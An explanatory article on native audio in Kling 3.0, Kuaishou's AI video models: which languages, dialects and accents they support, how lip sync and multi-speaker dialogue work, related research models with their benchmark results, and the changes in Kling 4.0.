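# Native audio in Kling 3.0: languages, dialects, accents and dialogue

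## What Kling 3.0 is and what native audio means

Kling 3.0 is a series of AI video and image models that Kling AI, then a business of the Chinese company Kuaishou, released in February 2026. A user types a description of a scene, with the dialogue in quotation marks, and gets back a clip of 3 to 15 seconds in which the people on screen speak those lines. The clip can also include footsteps, wind or the hum of a room, so the user doesn't have to record an actor or add a soundtrack separately.

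Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Model User Guide* (2026) gives a typical example. The prompt (the instruction that the user types) places a young woman and a young man at a table on the terrace of a European villa. She swirls the juice in her glass, looks at the woods and says, "These trees will turn yellow in a month, won't they?" He lowers his head and answers that they will be green again next summer. She asks whether he is always this optimistic or just about summer, and he replies, "Only about summers with you." The prompt also includes a few camera directions, and the user supplied a still picture with it. The prompt doesn't describe either voice, so the model generates the pitch, the pace and the pauses between lines without instructions.

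Those four lines total 31 words, which would take a little over twelve seconds to say at an ordinary pace of about 150 words a minute, so one clip has room for only a short exchange. Anything longer takes several clips, and the voices have to match across them, which is why Kling lets users attach a voice to a saved character. Users can also turn sound off and pay less.

### Native audio, lip sync and the words for kinds of speech

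Native audio is sound that a video model generates together with the picture. If the prompt describes a wooden door slamming shut, the model generates the bang along with the moving door, so nobody has to find a recording and line it up. Kling's users had to add sound separately until December 2025. Kling AI's *KLING VIDEO 2.6 User Guide* (2025) describes the company's earlier video models as silent and explains that creators had to find voiceovers, add effects and adjust the pace by hand. The guide also mentions a separate Kling tool that generates sound effects from text or an uploaded video. Its output is not native audio because the tool doesn't generate the picture.

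Native audio covers more than speech. Kling says Video 2.6, its first model with the feature, can generate narration, dialogue, singing and rap, background sound such as traffic or waves, and the sounds of objects and actions, such as breaking glass. For the 3.0 series, Kling AI's audio guide advises users to describe the acoustic setting as plainly as the visible one, such as an indoor living room with a faint air-conditioner hum.

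Speech is harder to get right than traffic noise because viewers can check it against the speaker's face. Lip sync is the agreement between mouth movements and speech, both in timing and in the mouth shapes that the sounds require. In a prompt from Kling AI's *Kling VIDEO 3.0 Omni Model User Guide* (2026), a man holding a cigarette says the word "pop", and a small puff of smoke has to leave his mouth on the consonant. His lips must meet for each *p* and part as the viewer hears it. The timing is wrong if they part a quarter of a second late, and the shape is wrong if they never meet, even if the mouth moves on time.

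An accent is a way of pronouncing a language. A Londoner and a New Yorker can say "I can't dance" with the same words but different vowels. A dialect is a regional variety that may differ in words and grammar as well as sound. For example, a Mandarin speaker says *bú shì* for "is not", while a Cantonese speaker says *m hai*. Kling lists Cantonese among the Chinese dialects, along with the speech of Beijing and Sichuan, although many linguists class it as a separate language.

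Code-switching is moving between languages within one conversation or one sentence, as when a shopkeeper asks "Anything else?" and the customer answers "No, gracias." Kling uses the term for two different things. In the launch announcement, Kling AI (2026) promised scenes in which each character speaks a different language. According to the Video 3.0 guide, a character can also change language within a single clip. This is presumably harder, since the character has to keep sounding like the same person in both languages.

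### The models in the series and their launch

Kling AI opened in June 2024 and claimed more than 60 million creators by the time it launched the 3.0 series. Its parent, Kuaishou, is best known for a short-video app of the same name, which averaged about 410 million daily users in 2025, according to the company's *Results Announcement for the Year Ended December 31, 2025*. In July 2026 Kuaishou agreed to move Kling into a separate company with outside investors while keeping it as a subsidiary, according to *可灵AI“单挑”字节谷歌* (2026), a report by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经).

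The Kling 3.0 series has four models. Video 3.0 and Video 3.0 Omni make video, and both have native audio. Image 3.0 and Image 3.0 Omni make still pictures and are not discussed further.

Kling 3.0 has two video models because each one upgrades an earlier model. Late in 2025 Kuaishou released Video 2.6 and Kling O1. Video 2.6 generated sound along with the picture, but users could not combine a starting image with Kling's "elements", which are saved characters or objects that they can reuse in later clips. Kling O1 could work from images, videos and elements, but its clips had no native audio. Video 3.0, the upgrade to 2.6, can keep an element consistent in a clip that starts from a given image. Video 3.0 Omni, the upgrade to O1, has native audio and lets users give elements voices.

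The two models therefore overlap a good deal, and either will do for a plain scene with dialogue. Omni suits productions with a lot of reference material, since it accepts up to seven images and elements for one clip. At launch, however, it could not rework existing footage and generate speech for it in the same step. The price table in the Omni guide lists native audio as "Not Supported Yet" for jobs in which the user supplies a video as input. Characters that users had built from a short video could still talk, as several do in the guide's examples.

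Sources differ by a day on the launch date. ForkLog's *Sora rival masters complex video editing* reproduces a post by Kling on X dated 4 February 2026, while the press release from Beijing is dated 5 February. Time zones may explain the difference. The user guides followed on 6 February.

At first, only subscribers to Ultra, Kling's most expensive plan, had access, and the company promised a public release "soon". According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI video model Kling 3.0 takes another step*, the company had not yet announced a release date, published technical documentation or said anything about an API, which would let developers use the model from their own software. A YouTube channel with early access expected subscribers to the other plans to get access within a week.

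Kling 3.0 is no longer the newest version. On 15 October 2026, Kling AI released Kling 4.0, which can generate clips of up to 30 seconds, according to *可灵4.0正式全量上线*, a news item from the technology outlet TMTPost (钛媒体). Test results for 3.0 may therefore understate what Kling can do now.

### What Video 2.6 already did with sound

Much of what a casual viewer would notice about sound in Kling 3.0 was already in Video 2.6, which Kling released on 3 December 2025. Users could start from text or an image and get voices, effects and background sound in a single pass. The examples in the 2.6 guide include a sports anchor at a news desk, a narrator selling a robot vacuum cleaner, a rapper in Brooklyn, and a book restorer whispering over the sound of a soft brush. Clips lasted 5 or 10 seconds, which is too short for the conversation on the terrace at an ordinary pace. Kling recommended 10 seconds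 for dialogue and singing.

Kling Video 2.6 generated speech in Chinese and English. If a user typed a line in any other language, the model translated it into English and voiced the translation. Kling 3.0 added Japanese, Korean and Spanish. Kling's later comparison of the two models has a single row for "Multilingual Support", with five languages in brackets, and marks Video 2.6 with a cross, which could mislead a reader into thinking that 2.6 had only one language.

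Dialogue in 2.6 took some care. Kling AI gave users four rules for scenes with several speakers, each with an example of what tends to go wrong:

- Give every character a unique label and repeat it exactly. A prompt that begins with "[Agent] says" and goes on with "he says" is prone to fail.
- Describe an action before the line that belongs to it. If the agent slams his hand on the table and then shouts, the model has a visible person to connect with the shout.
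- Give each character a distinct voice, such as "raspy, deep" against "clear, fearful". "Man" and "woman" are too vague.
- Put a linking word such as "Immediately" between two lines. Without one, the model may give both lines to the same character.

Many of the guide's two-person scenes also include a note after each line that the other person "remains silent" while it is spoken. Scripts don't normally need this note, which suggests that the wrong character's mouth moved often enough for Kling to make it a regular precaution.

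Video 2.6 also had a feature called Voice Control that let users assign a voice to a character. Kling recommended it for conversations between two people and warned that results might get worse with three or more.

### What changed in Video 3.0

Kling AI compares the two models in the Video 3.0 guide. The rows about sound are below, with details from the 2.6 guide in the last column.

| Feature | Video 2.6 | Video 3.0 | What Video 2.6 had |
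|---|---|---|---|
| Native audio | Yes | Yes | Speech, singing, effects and background sound |
| Speech in Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish | No | Yes | Chinese and English only |
| Dialects and accents | No | Yes | Labels for tone, emotion and pace |
| Matching lines to three or more characters | No | Yes | Two speakers recommended with Voice Control |
| Clips of 15 seconds | No | Yes | 5 or 10 seconds |

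Kling made this table about its own products. A "yes" means that Kling offers the feature, but the table doesn't show how often it works. A "no" doesn't rule out that the model sometimes produced the feature anyway. For example, one prompt in the 2.6 guide describes an Indian entrepreneur on stage at a technology summit and asks for a "loud voice" and then a "passionate voice", but not for an Indian accent. The model may well have given him one now and then because of the description, but users had no supported way to ask for it or for a different accent. In 3.0, they name the accent or dialect in the prompt.

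The row about three or more characters probably matters most for anyone writing scenes. A model can get most two-person conversations right by alternating between the speakers, but with three people, either of the two who were just silent could speak next. The workaround from 2.6 also becomes clumsy, since every line would need a note about two silent people. Video 3.0 users can write the scene more like an ordinary script, with a name, a word or two on delivery, and the line.

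Kling calls this ability "multi-character coreference". Coreference means that two expressions refer to the same person, as "the man" and "he" often do. Kling advised users to avoid this in its 2.6 guide, but its terrace prompt for Video 3.0 follows a close-up of "the man" with "he lowers his head and says". The clip is weak evidence of reliability because Kling chose which clips to publish, but the company evidently no longer thought users had to avoid pronouns.

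Video 3.0 can also combine several camera shots, with cuts between them, in a single clip, which 2.6 could not do. Kling calls this "multi-shot". Although it isn't an audio feature, it affects dialogue because a conversation can cut from one speaker's face to the other's. Close-ups may make lip sync easier, since the model has only one mouth to animate, but they may also make mistakes more visible.

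## How one model can generate speech and moving lips together

A developer can create a talking character with AI in three ways: generate a silent video and add sound to it, animate a face to fit an audio recording, or generate picture and sound at once. Kuaishou researchers have published models of all three kinds. Kling 3.0 generates both at once, but Kling has published very little about how, so most of the detail below comes from Apollo, a joint audio-video model that Kuaishou researchers published in January 2026.

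### Adding sound to a finished video

Foley artists watch a film and record footsteps, rustling clothes and slamming doors to match it. *Kling-Foley* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that does a similar job, generating a stereo soundtrack from a silent clip, with or without a text description. One component extracts what each frame shows, such as a dog or a door. Another, called Synchformer, extracts cues about when things happen.

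Wang and colleagues tested Kling-Foley on 15,220 clips from VGGSound, a public collection of videos with sound. The estimated gap between sound and picture averaged 0.43 seconds, compared with 0.45 for MMAudio, the strongest earlier model. Synchformer produced these estimates and also supplied Kling-Foley's timing cues, which may bias the comparison in Kling-Foley's favor. *ControlFoley* (2026) has since reported better results than Kling-Foley on three datasets, including Kuaishou's own.

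This works for a barking dog but poorly for dialogue. Suppose the woman on the terrace moves her mouth for two seconds in the finished video, but her line takes three seconds to say. Kling-Foley can't change the picture, so no soundtrack will fit. It also takes no separate script, only the general description. Wang and colleagues list layered voices in a crowd among the sounds it handles badly, and warn that sound and picture may drift out of sync in videos longer than 20 seconds.

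### Fitting a face to a recording

KlingAvatar 2.0 animates a character to match recorded speech instead of generating the speech and video together. The user supplies a picture of the character, the recording and written instructions, and the model produces up to five minutes of video. The recording already contains the words, voice and accent, so the model only has to generate the visuals.

With two people in the picture, the model also has to match each recording to the right face. According to the Kling Team's *KlingAvatar 2.0 Technical Report* (2025), the model predicts a mask for each character, which outlines the area the character occupies in each frame. Each recording influences only the area inside its own character's mask. When the man on the terrace speaks, his recording drives his mouth and has no direct effect on the woman's.

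The Kling Team asked people to compare KlingAvatar 2.0 with three other systems on 300 test cases, split equally between Chinese speech, English speech and singing. The score is wins plus ties divided by losses plus ties, so 1 means an even match. Overall, KlingAvatar 2.0 scored 1.26 against the commercial service HeyGen and 1.73 against its own predecessor. For agreement between face, lips and speech, it scored only 0.86 against HeyGen and 0.80 against its predecessor, so people preferred both older Kling and HeyGen results on this measure. The Kling Team nevertheless claims "accurate lip synchronization" in the report's abstract. Livelier movement may be part of the reason for the lower scores, since the new model scored 2.47 against the old one for expressiveness and a moving face is harder to synchronise.

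The drawback of this method is that someone has to make the recording first, and it can't change afterward. If the actor pauses in an awkward place, the animated character has to pause there too.

### What Kling has published about 3.0

Kling AI does not appear to have published a technical report on Kling 3.0. At launch, The Decoder could point only to a paper on the Omni models from December 2025, when Kling O1 still produced silent clips. Nine months later, *CAST-Bench* (2026), an academic test of audio-video models, cited that paper and the press release for 3.0, but no technical report on 3.0.

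Most of what Kling has published is marketing. Kling AI's *All You Need to Know About Kling VIDEO 3.0* (2026) describes a "unified training framework" in which text, images and audio form "a single stream of information", and says the model generates picture, voices and effects in a single pass.

Taken literally, this means that Kling 3.0 doesn't make a silent video and then dub it. Kling hasn't disclosed the model's size, its training data, how it represents the script, or whether picture and sound go through the same layers of the network. A model could reasonably be called "unified" even if they don't. *DreamX-Creator* (2026), for example, describes an open model that generates picture and sound together but keeps them in two separate streams, which exchange information in both directions.

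Apollo is a useful stand-in for Kling 3.0 because it comes from the same company and also generates speech and video together. It is also titled Klear, the name used in *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (2026). *MM-Sonate* (Qiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds some details and describes a sister model that can also copy a voice from a recording. No public source shows that Kling 3.0 uses either design.

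### Compressing picture and sound

Raw video and sound contain too many numbers for a model to generate directly, so Apollo works with compressed versions called latents. An encoder turns a clip into latents, and a decoder turns them back into video and sound.

For sound, the encoder starts from 44,100 samples a second and shortens the sequence by a factor of 1,024:

44,100 / 1,024 ≈ 43 audio latents a second

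Each latent therefore covers about 23 milliseconds, and a 15-second clip has roughly 645 of them.

The picture has only three time steps a second, but each step is a grid of positions. The encoder shrinks height and width by a factor of 16, so a picture of 1,280 by 720 pixels becomes a grid of 80 by 45, or 3,600 positions. Fifteen seconds of video has 45 steps and therefore 162,000 positions for the picture, about 250 times as many as for the sound.

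A speaker at an ordinary pace produces perhaps ten phonemes a second (phonemes are the individual sounds of a language, such as the *p* in "pop"). With only three video steps a second, each step has to capture the lip movements for three or four phonemes. It can do this because every grid position holds many numbers, which can describe how the mouth moves during that third of a second as well as how it looks. The decoder then turns these numbers into individual frames. Some detail is lost in the process, which Qiang and colleagues list among their model's limitations.

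### Turning noise into a clip

Apollo generates latents by flow matching, a method in which a network learns to turn random noise into a clip by small steps. Let x₁ be the latents of a real clip from the training data and x₀ a set of random numbers of the same size. For each training example, the computer picks a time t between 0 and 1 and mixes the two:

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

At t = 0 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the real clip. In between, it moves along a straight line from one to the other, and its velocity is the derivative with respect to t:

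u = x₁ − x₀

The network gets the mixture, the time t and the conditions C, which include the captions, the script and any starting image. It has to predict the velocity. Training adjusts the network's weights θ to make the average squared error as small as possible:

L(θ) = E ‖ v_θ(t, C, xₜ) − (x₁ − x₀) ‖²

Here v_θ is the network's prediction, and E is the average over many clips, noise samples and times. For example, if one number in a latent has a noise value of −1 and a real value of 3, then at t = 0.25 the mixture is 0 and the correct velocity is 4. If the network predicts a velocity of 3, the squared error is 1.

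To generate a new clip, the program starts from noise and, with no real clip to move towards, uses the network to predict a velocity. It takes a small step in that direction, then repeats the process. Qiang and colleagues use steps of 0.05, so their model needs 20 steps to turn noise into finished latents. In a joint model, the picture and sound latents go through these steps together, and at the halfway point both are still half noise.

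### How lips and phonemes constrain each other

The network that predicts the velocity is a transformer, the type of network that also underlies chatbots. Its central operation is attention, in which each position in the data collects information from other positions. Position i has a query qᵢ, and every position j has a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ, all of them lists of numbers that the network computes. The output for position i is a weighted average of the values:

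outputᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, with weights wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

where d is the length of the queries and keys. The better a query matches a key, the more of that position's information gets through.

Apollo runs attention jointly over four streams: the video latents, the caption for the picture, the audio latents, and the text for the sound. The last includes both a description of the sound and the characters' dialogue. Any position in one stream can use information from any position in the others. A patch of video around the mouth can therefore use the audio from the same moment, and the audio can use both the dialogue and the video of the mouth.

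For this to help with lip sync, the network must match moments across streams that run at different rates. If it only counted latents, audio latent 30 (0.7 seconds into the clip) would appear to coincide with step 30 of the video (10 seconds in). Apollo therefore gives picture and sound shared time positions. Wang and colleagues describe one way to do this in Kling-Foley. They encode each position as a rotation of the queries and keys, so the match between two positions depends on how far apart they are, and they rescale the video rotations to fit the audio's faster rate.

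In an example from Kling's guide, a man says "pop" and lets out a puff of smoke. Early in the process, both streams are mostly noise, and the word could fall anywhere within half a second or so. If the audio latents begin to form a burst of sound at 2.1 seconds, the network's prediction for the mouth shifts towards lips that part at that moment, because such a burst nearly always comes with lips that have just been closed in the training data. The video can also affect the audio. If a cup covers the man's mouth until 2.3 seconds, the audio prediction can shift towards a later burst, because the sound isn't fixed yet. Both streams can shift to a matching time, whereas Kling-Foley can adjust only the sound and KlingAvatar 2.0 only the face.

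Attention makes this exchange possible, but Wang and colleagues stress that joint attention alone does not keep sound and picture in time, so they added a separate synchronisation component to Kling-Foley. Apollo relies on shared positions, a single network and a lot of training.

### Training on clips with parts missing

During training, Apollo's developers randomly hide, or mask, the picture or the sound of some clips. The network learns to generate silent video from text, or sound alone, as well as both together. They report that training on the separate tasks improves the joint one. A version trained only to generate silent video and video with sound from text got 4.4% of words wrong. Training on all the tasks reduced this to 2.8% and also improved lip sync.

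Training has three stages. The first teaches basic skills on the full range of data, the second focuses on what the model still does badly, and the third uses a smaller set of high-quality clips. Results were considerably worse without this schedule.

The dataset has 81 million captioned samples, too many for people to label, so the developers used software to transcribe the speech. They also sorted clips with one speaker and clips with several into separate sets. The network can learn how a mouth moves during speech from clips with one speaker, but it needs clips with several people to learn that the others' mouths should stay closed while one person talks.

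Automatic transcripts could be a weak point for dialects and accents. If the software transcribes a Cantonese sentence incorrectly, the network learns to connect the wrong words with those sounds. Descriptions of the speakers matter too, since a model can hardly learn to produce an Indian accent on request if no caption mentions one. For MM-Sonate, Qiang and colleagues list gender, age, emotion, style and accent among the voice features a user can describe in words. They do not list dialect, and they report no test of how well the model produces accents.

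MM-Sonate also converts the script into phonemes before passing it to the network. This should make speech clearer, since the network doesn't have to learn that "though" and "tough" sound different. But it may make dialects harder, because a converter built for Mandarin would turn the written words for "is not" into *bú shì* whatever dialect the user requested.

For conversations, Qiang and colleagues label the two speakers' lines and add a learned speaker code to every phoneme. The code marks each sound as the first or second speaker's, even when the user hasn't supplied a recording of either voice. The paper describes this only for two speakers, while Kling advertises three or more for Video 3.0.

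### How well the joint models do

The Apollo and MM-Sonate papers report tests on Verse-Bench, a public set of test cases for audio-video generation, using three measures of speech and timing. Word error rate is the share of words that are wrong, missing or added when a speech recognition transcript of the clip is compared with the requested text. Lip-sync confidence is a score from the program SyncNet for how clearly the mouth movements match the speech, and higher is better. Offset is the time gap between sound and picture, as estimated by another program, Synchformer.

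JavisDiT, Universe-1 and Ovi are earlier joint models from other groups. In the last row, OpenSora makes a silent video and See&Hear then adds the sound.

| Model | Word error rate | Lip-sync confidence | Offset (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | 2.8% | 6.79 | 0.65 |
| MM-Sonate | 2.0% | 6.51 | 0.76 |
| Ovi | 3.5% | 4.28 | 0.82 |
| Universe-1 | 18.0% | 3.92 | 0.98 |
| JavisDiT | 25.6% | 3.94 | 0.92 |
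| OpenSora + See&Hear | 33.7% | 2.85 | 0.86 |

People can follow Ovi's speech, whereas JavisDiT's often turns to mumbling. The differences among the top three models are small. At 2.8%, Apollo would get about one word wrong in the 31-word conversation on the terrace, and so would Ovi. The recognition software also makes mistakes. In a separate test of voice copying, Qiang and colleagues ran it on real English recordings and got an error rate of 2.14%, slightly higher than the 2.07% for their model's speech. Error rates below about 3% are therefore little help in judging which model speaks more clearly.

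Apollo and MM-Sonate are clearly ahead of Ovi in lip sync. The offsets are less informative, and are better for ranking models than for measuring what viewers would notice, because a real delay of 0.65 seconds would ruin a close-up. The Apollo paper also describes its model as comparable to Veo 3, Google's video model, but its main table of results doesn't include Veo 3.

Clear speech and good lip sync don't always improve together. Like many generators, MM-Sonate exaggerates the difference between a prediction that uses the user's instructions and one that doesn't. Qiang and colleagues tried several substitutes for the missing voice in the second prediction. Natural background noise gave the clearest speech, with an error rate of 2.06% against 3.17% for the worst option. They chose it even though its lip-sync confidence was 5.94, below the 6.12 of the best setting for lip sync.

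Apollo's developers credit much of its success to its single "tower", meaning that picture and sound go through the same stack of layers. When they built a version with two linked towers, the word error rate rose from 2.8% to 67.5%, and lip-sync confidence fell from 6.79 to 3.76. However, that version's audio tower started from random weights because they had no suitable trained one. They report that a pretrained audio tower also did worse, but give no figures. Ovi also has two towers, and its word error rate is only 3.5%. The experiment therefore doesn't show that Kling 3.0 would need a single tower to speak clearly.

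Some shots remain difficult even when average scores are good. Qiang and colleagues report that MM-Sonate synchronises lips with speech well when the face is turned fully or almost fully towards the camera, but that the two can fall out of sync when the head is at an extreme angle, the camera moves fast or something covers much of the face.

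## A conversation in Madrid: the five supported languages

An example in Kling AI's Video 3.0 guide takes place outside a bakery in the old streets of Madrid. A Chinese woman asks the shop clerk, "Disculpe, ¿dónde está la plaza mayor?" (Excuse me, where is the main square?). The clerk points ahead and answers, "Por allí, a dos calles. Muy cerca" (That way, two streets. Very close). The man travelling with her says "Muchas gracias", and the two tourists walk off in that direction.

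Kling wrote the prompt in English, except for the three spoken lines. Each line follows its speaker's name and a note in brackets. The woman's note specifies slow speech "with an awkward accent, in Spanish". The clerk's note calls for a light, cheerful tone and for pointing while answering. The man's note gives only the language, which leaves his tone to the model.

The user also supplied a still picture, and the prompt describes people by their appearance in it. The clerk has white hair and the man wears a gray hoodie. These details help the model match each line of dialogue to the right person.

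The three lines total 26 syllables, which a fluent speaker could say in about four seconds. Even at the tourist's slower pace, a clip has time for the walk up to the shop and the nods between lines. In its audio guide, Kling AI recommends short lines and simple grammar, such as the clerk's verbless answer, to help the model keep a natural rhythm.

### Writing lines in the five languages

Kling 3.0 can generate speech in Chinese, English, Japanese, Korean and Spanish. The user types the line in the language to be spoken, and the model matches the pronunciation to the text.

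A language label such as "in Spanish" seems to be optional in a prompt. In the Video 3.0 guide's Japanese scene, a boy hands a girl a packed lunch at a railway station, and Kling labels neither line of dialogue as Japanese. In another scene, two Korean students talk on a school rooftop. Kling published this prompt twice, once with every line labeled as Korean and once without any language labels.

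Labels should still help when a word is written the same way in two languages. "Plaza" and "mayor" are words in both English and Spanish, but English speakers stress the first syllable of "mayor" and Spanish speakers the second. The Japanese boy asks 大丈夫? (*daijōbu*, "is it all right?"), but a Mandarin speaker would read the same characters as *dàzhàngfu*, "a real man". In both cases the rest of the sentence makes the language clear, but a line of one or two words might not.

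Kling's guides don't describe a way to type a line in English and have a character say it in Korean, so a user who doesn't know Korean needs a translation first. Its level of politeness has to suit the relationship between the characters. In the Video 3.0 guide's other Korean scene, a noble lady speaks to her maid with plain verb endings and a familiar word for "you", and the maid answers with a polite ending. If the user typed the wrong level of politeness, the model would presumably voice it as typed.

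Kling AI suggests that brands use the languages to adapt one visual idea for advertising in several countries. Each version would be a new clip, because the model generates the picture along with the speech. The Spanish and Korean versions of an advertisement would differ in gesture and timing even if both started from the same image. Ordinary dubbing keeps the picture identical, but the lips match only the original language.

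### What happens to French or Hindi

If a user types dialogue in any other language, the model translates it into English, according to the Kling AI guide to Video 3.0. If the user moves the bakery to Lyon and writes the woman's line as "Excusez-moi, où est la gare ?", she should say "Excuse me, where is the station?", with her lips forming the English words. Hindi dialogue would also be translated into English.

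The table below shows how Kling's stated rules apply to one question in five languages. It does not record test results. The last column is for Kling 4.0.

| Line in the prompt | Language | Speech in Kling 3.0 | Speech in Kling 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ¿Dónde está la estación? | Spanish | Spanish | Spanish |
| Où est la gare ? | French | English: "Where is the station?" | French |
| स्टेशन कहाँ है? | Hindi | English: "Where is the station?" | Hindi |
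| Onde fica a estação? | Portuguese | English: "Where is the station?" | Portuguese |
| Dov'è la stazione? | Italian | English: "Where is the station?" | Not stated |

A request for directions translates well enough, but some dialogue doesn't. French has a familiar and a formal "you", and Hindi has three forms. A couple in a French drama might move from *vous* to *tu* halfway through a scene, and the English version would lose that change. It would also be odd for two people in a Lyon bakery to speak English to each other for no reason.

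Kling avoids the problem in its own example of a Parisian scene, a perfume advertisement with French piano music. The prompt describes the narrator as French, but Kling wrote her lines in English.

Kling also doesn't explain how the translation rule applies in some common cases. Many Hindi speakers mix in English words and type in Latin letters, as in "Train late hai, yaar" (the train's late, mate). The model might translate the whole line or try to say it as written. It's also unclear how it would handle a single "bonjour" in an English sentence.

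Anyone who needs French speech from 3.0 could turn the sound off and add a voice afterwards, but would lose the lip sync. KlingAvatar 2.0 may be a better choice because it works from a recording, which would already be in French, though Kling's published comparison of that model included no French speech.

Kling does not appear to have added any languages to 3.0 after the launch. Adobe, which offers the model in its Firefly app, listed the same five in July 2026. The Video 3.0 guide still listed them in late October, as did the audio guide in late November, when Kling 4.0 was already out.

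### Switching languages within a scene

The tutorial in Kling's audio guide covers conversations between characters who speak different languages, but not one character switching between languages. Kling AI tells the user to choose two elements with different voices and write each character's replies in that character's language. Each character's name, line and delivery note should stay close together, with cues such as "whispers" or "exclaims" where useful.

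To illustrate this, Kling suggests that a Japanese boy could ask a question in Japanese and a Japanese girl could answer "in the same language or a different one". Only an answer in a different language would involve switching. Neither of the two full prompts in the guide includes a switch. One is the Korean rooftop scene, and the other is a conversation in English between four members of a family.

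The Madrid scene could be extended to test language switching. The clerk might notice the woman's accent and answer in English, as people in tourist districts often do, so the model would have to change language between speakers. The woman could then repeat the directions to her companion in Mandarin, her own language. This switch is harder because her voice would have to stay recognisably the same while losing the awkward accent she had in Spanish.

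None of Kling's Spanish, Japanese or Korean scenes includes a switch like this. The closest published example is an office scene in which a manager speaks Cantonese but uses 13 English words in four sentences, including "logic", "proposal" and "client". Kling presents the scene as a demonstration of dialect, but it also shows a kind of code-switching within sentences that is common in Hong Kong offices. In the guide to Video 3.0 Omni, a stand-up comedian complains in Chinese about losing to someone called "Kid", but a single English name is a much easier case.

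An American pronunciation of the English words is not always right. At the Japanese station, the girl promises to "LINE" the boy when she arrives, meaning she will message him on the LINE app. Japanese speakers pronounce the name roughly like "rain", so an American "line" in the middle of her sentence would sound like another person's voice.

There are technical reasons to expect mistakes when speakers mix languages. MM-Sonate, the Kuaishou model that converts scripts into phonemes, would have to identify the language of each word before choosing the right sounds. Even "Where is the Plaza Mayor?" poses this problem, since a tourist might pronounce the name in the English or the Spanish way. Clips in which someone changes language are also presumably much rarer in training data than single-language clips. Kling hasn't disclosed how 3.0 handles either problem.

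No named reviewer appears to have published a test of Kling 3.0 in which characters converse in two languages or one character switches between them. The Cantonese clip suggests that the model can handle English words inside a Chinese sentence at least sometimes, but Kling chose that clip. The evidence for conversations across languages is weaker, because it consists only of Kling's description of the feature.

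### How well it speaks each language

The newsletter AI Fire judged lip sync in 3.0 noticeably better than in Video 2.6 but still imperfect. It mentioned English, Chinese and Spanish as examples of languages characters can speak, but it judged the model as a whole rather than each language. *MultiRef-Compass* (2026), an academic test of audio-video models, reports results for English and Chinese speech separately.

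There seem to be no published accuracy figures for Japanese, Korean or Spanish, and no detailed listening test by a named reviewer. The remaining evidence is clips that Kling selected itself, including one scene in Japanese, two in Korean and one in Spanish in the Video 3.0 guide.

Good results in English or Chinese would not guarantee good results in the other three languages. Video 2.6 already generated speech in English and Chinese, so Kling has had longer to work on them and may well have more training data for them. Each language also has its own difficulties, and several appear in Kling's example scenes.

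In Japanese, one character can have several readings. The boy at the station says he made the lunch in a hurry, 急いで, pronounced *isoide*. Its first character is read *kyū* in the word for an express train, so the model has to get the reading from context. A wrong reading could turn the word into nonsense, and a transcript would probably show the mistake.

Korean spelling is fairly regular, but some sounds change when they are next to each other. The student on the rooftop asks about homework, 숙제, which is spelled *suk-je*. Korean speakers tense the *j*, so it sounds closer to *suk-jje*. A model that missed the change would still be understandable but would sound slightly robotic or foreign.

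The Spanish scene is difficult because pronunciation varies by region. Most people in Madrid pronounce the *z* in "plaza" and the *c* in "cerca" and "gracias" like the *th* in "think", while most Latin Americans use an *s*. The *s* is also correct Spanish, but it would be a strange choice for the clerk, a white-haired Spaniard in a Madrid bakery. Kling's prompt includes the clerk's nationality but no request for a Madrid accent, and the regional varieties that Kling names for 3.0 are all Chinese or English.

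Word error rate would miss this last kind of mistake, since speech recognition software should write "gracias" whichever sound the clerk uses. The software might also silently correct the Korean consonant. A fair comparison of the five languages would need native listeners as well as transcripts.

### What Kling 4.0 changed

Kling opened a faster, cheaper version called 4.0 Flash to some subscribers on 28 September 2026, a little over two weeks before the full release. *快手可灵 AI Kling 4.0 将于 10 月上线，支持 4K HDR 与 30 秒视频生成* (杨, 2026) reproduces the company's feature list, which adds Portuguese, German, French and Hindi to the earlier five languages.

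Kling's list ends with the Chinese word 等, which can mean "and so on", so the list may be incomplete. However, the technology site 爱范儿's *可灵4.0首发实测，国产AI视频再次掀桌？* (2026) puts the total at nine. The choice of accents and dialects seems to have changed less. Kling names the same eight for 4.0 as for 3.0, five Chinese and three English.

For users with French or Hindi dialogue, the new languages are the most important change, since 4.0 should voice the lines as written. The feature list doesn't cover what happens to dialogue in languages that are still missing, such as Italian or Arabic. Kling may have kept the English fallback, but it isn't safe to assume so.

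Kling also presents two-channel stereo as an improvement in 4.0. Stereo carries separate sound for the left and right ears. A scooter could pass from left to right behind the tourists in Madrid, and the clerk's voice could come from the clerk's side of the picture. The company claims this gives the sound more depth and brings it closer to a recording made on set.

According to Kling, 4.0 also matches mouth shapes to speech more accurately and coordinates dialogue better with the acting. 杨's copy of the feature list has no measurements of this, so it's hard to tell how large the improvement is.

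The longer clips may matter just as much for conversation. At 150 words a minute without pauses, the 15-second limit in 3.0 fits about 37 words of English, while 30 seconds fits 75. In a single 30-second clip, the Madrid tourists could get their directions, misunderstand them and ask again. Users can also combine saved voices with images, videos and characters, up to 15 references in total, as 杨 reports in *可灵AI新一代模型Kling 4.0正式上线，支持最高10-bit HDR、30秒原生直出* (2026).

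爱范儿 tried Kling 4.0 before its full release by generating a tense family dinner in the style of 1980s Taiwanese cinema. The father says wearily, in Cantonese, that the place where he has worked for more than ten years is suddenly closing. The reviewers found his lip sync extremely accurate and heard different background sounds in each ear. This is encouraging for lip sync and stereo, though it comes from one scene in an enthusiastic review. It is also weak evidence about the new languages, because Kling 3.0 could already generate Cantonese.

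## A Cantonese manager and an Indian-accented diner: dialects and accents

In one prompt from the Video 3.0 guide, a middle-aged man in a Western restaurant orders a seafood pasta and a medium-rare filet mignon, then looks up and asks, "And, do you have any drink recommendations?" Kling AI specifies that he speaks English with an Indian accent, but nothing in the wording or spelling of his 23 words indicates one.

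In the same guide's office scene, the manager who mixes English into his Cantonese leans back with a tired, disdainful look and criticises a colleague's work. He doesn't buy the logic, he thinks the proposal is a mess, and he wants the final version tomorrow morning. This prompt names the dialect too, but Kling also wrote the speech in the words that a Hong Kong speaker would use. Several of them differ from Mandarin:

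| Meaning | Mandarin | The manager's word |
|---|---|---|
| not | 不 (*bù*) | 唔 (*m*) |
| we | 我们 (*wǒmen*) | 我哋 (*ngoh deih*) |
| so (messy) | 这么 (*zhème*) | 咁 (*gam*) |
| how | 怎么 (*zěnme*) | 点样 (*dim yeung*) |
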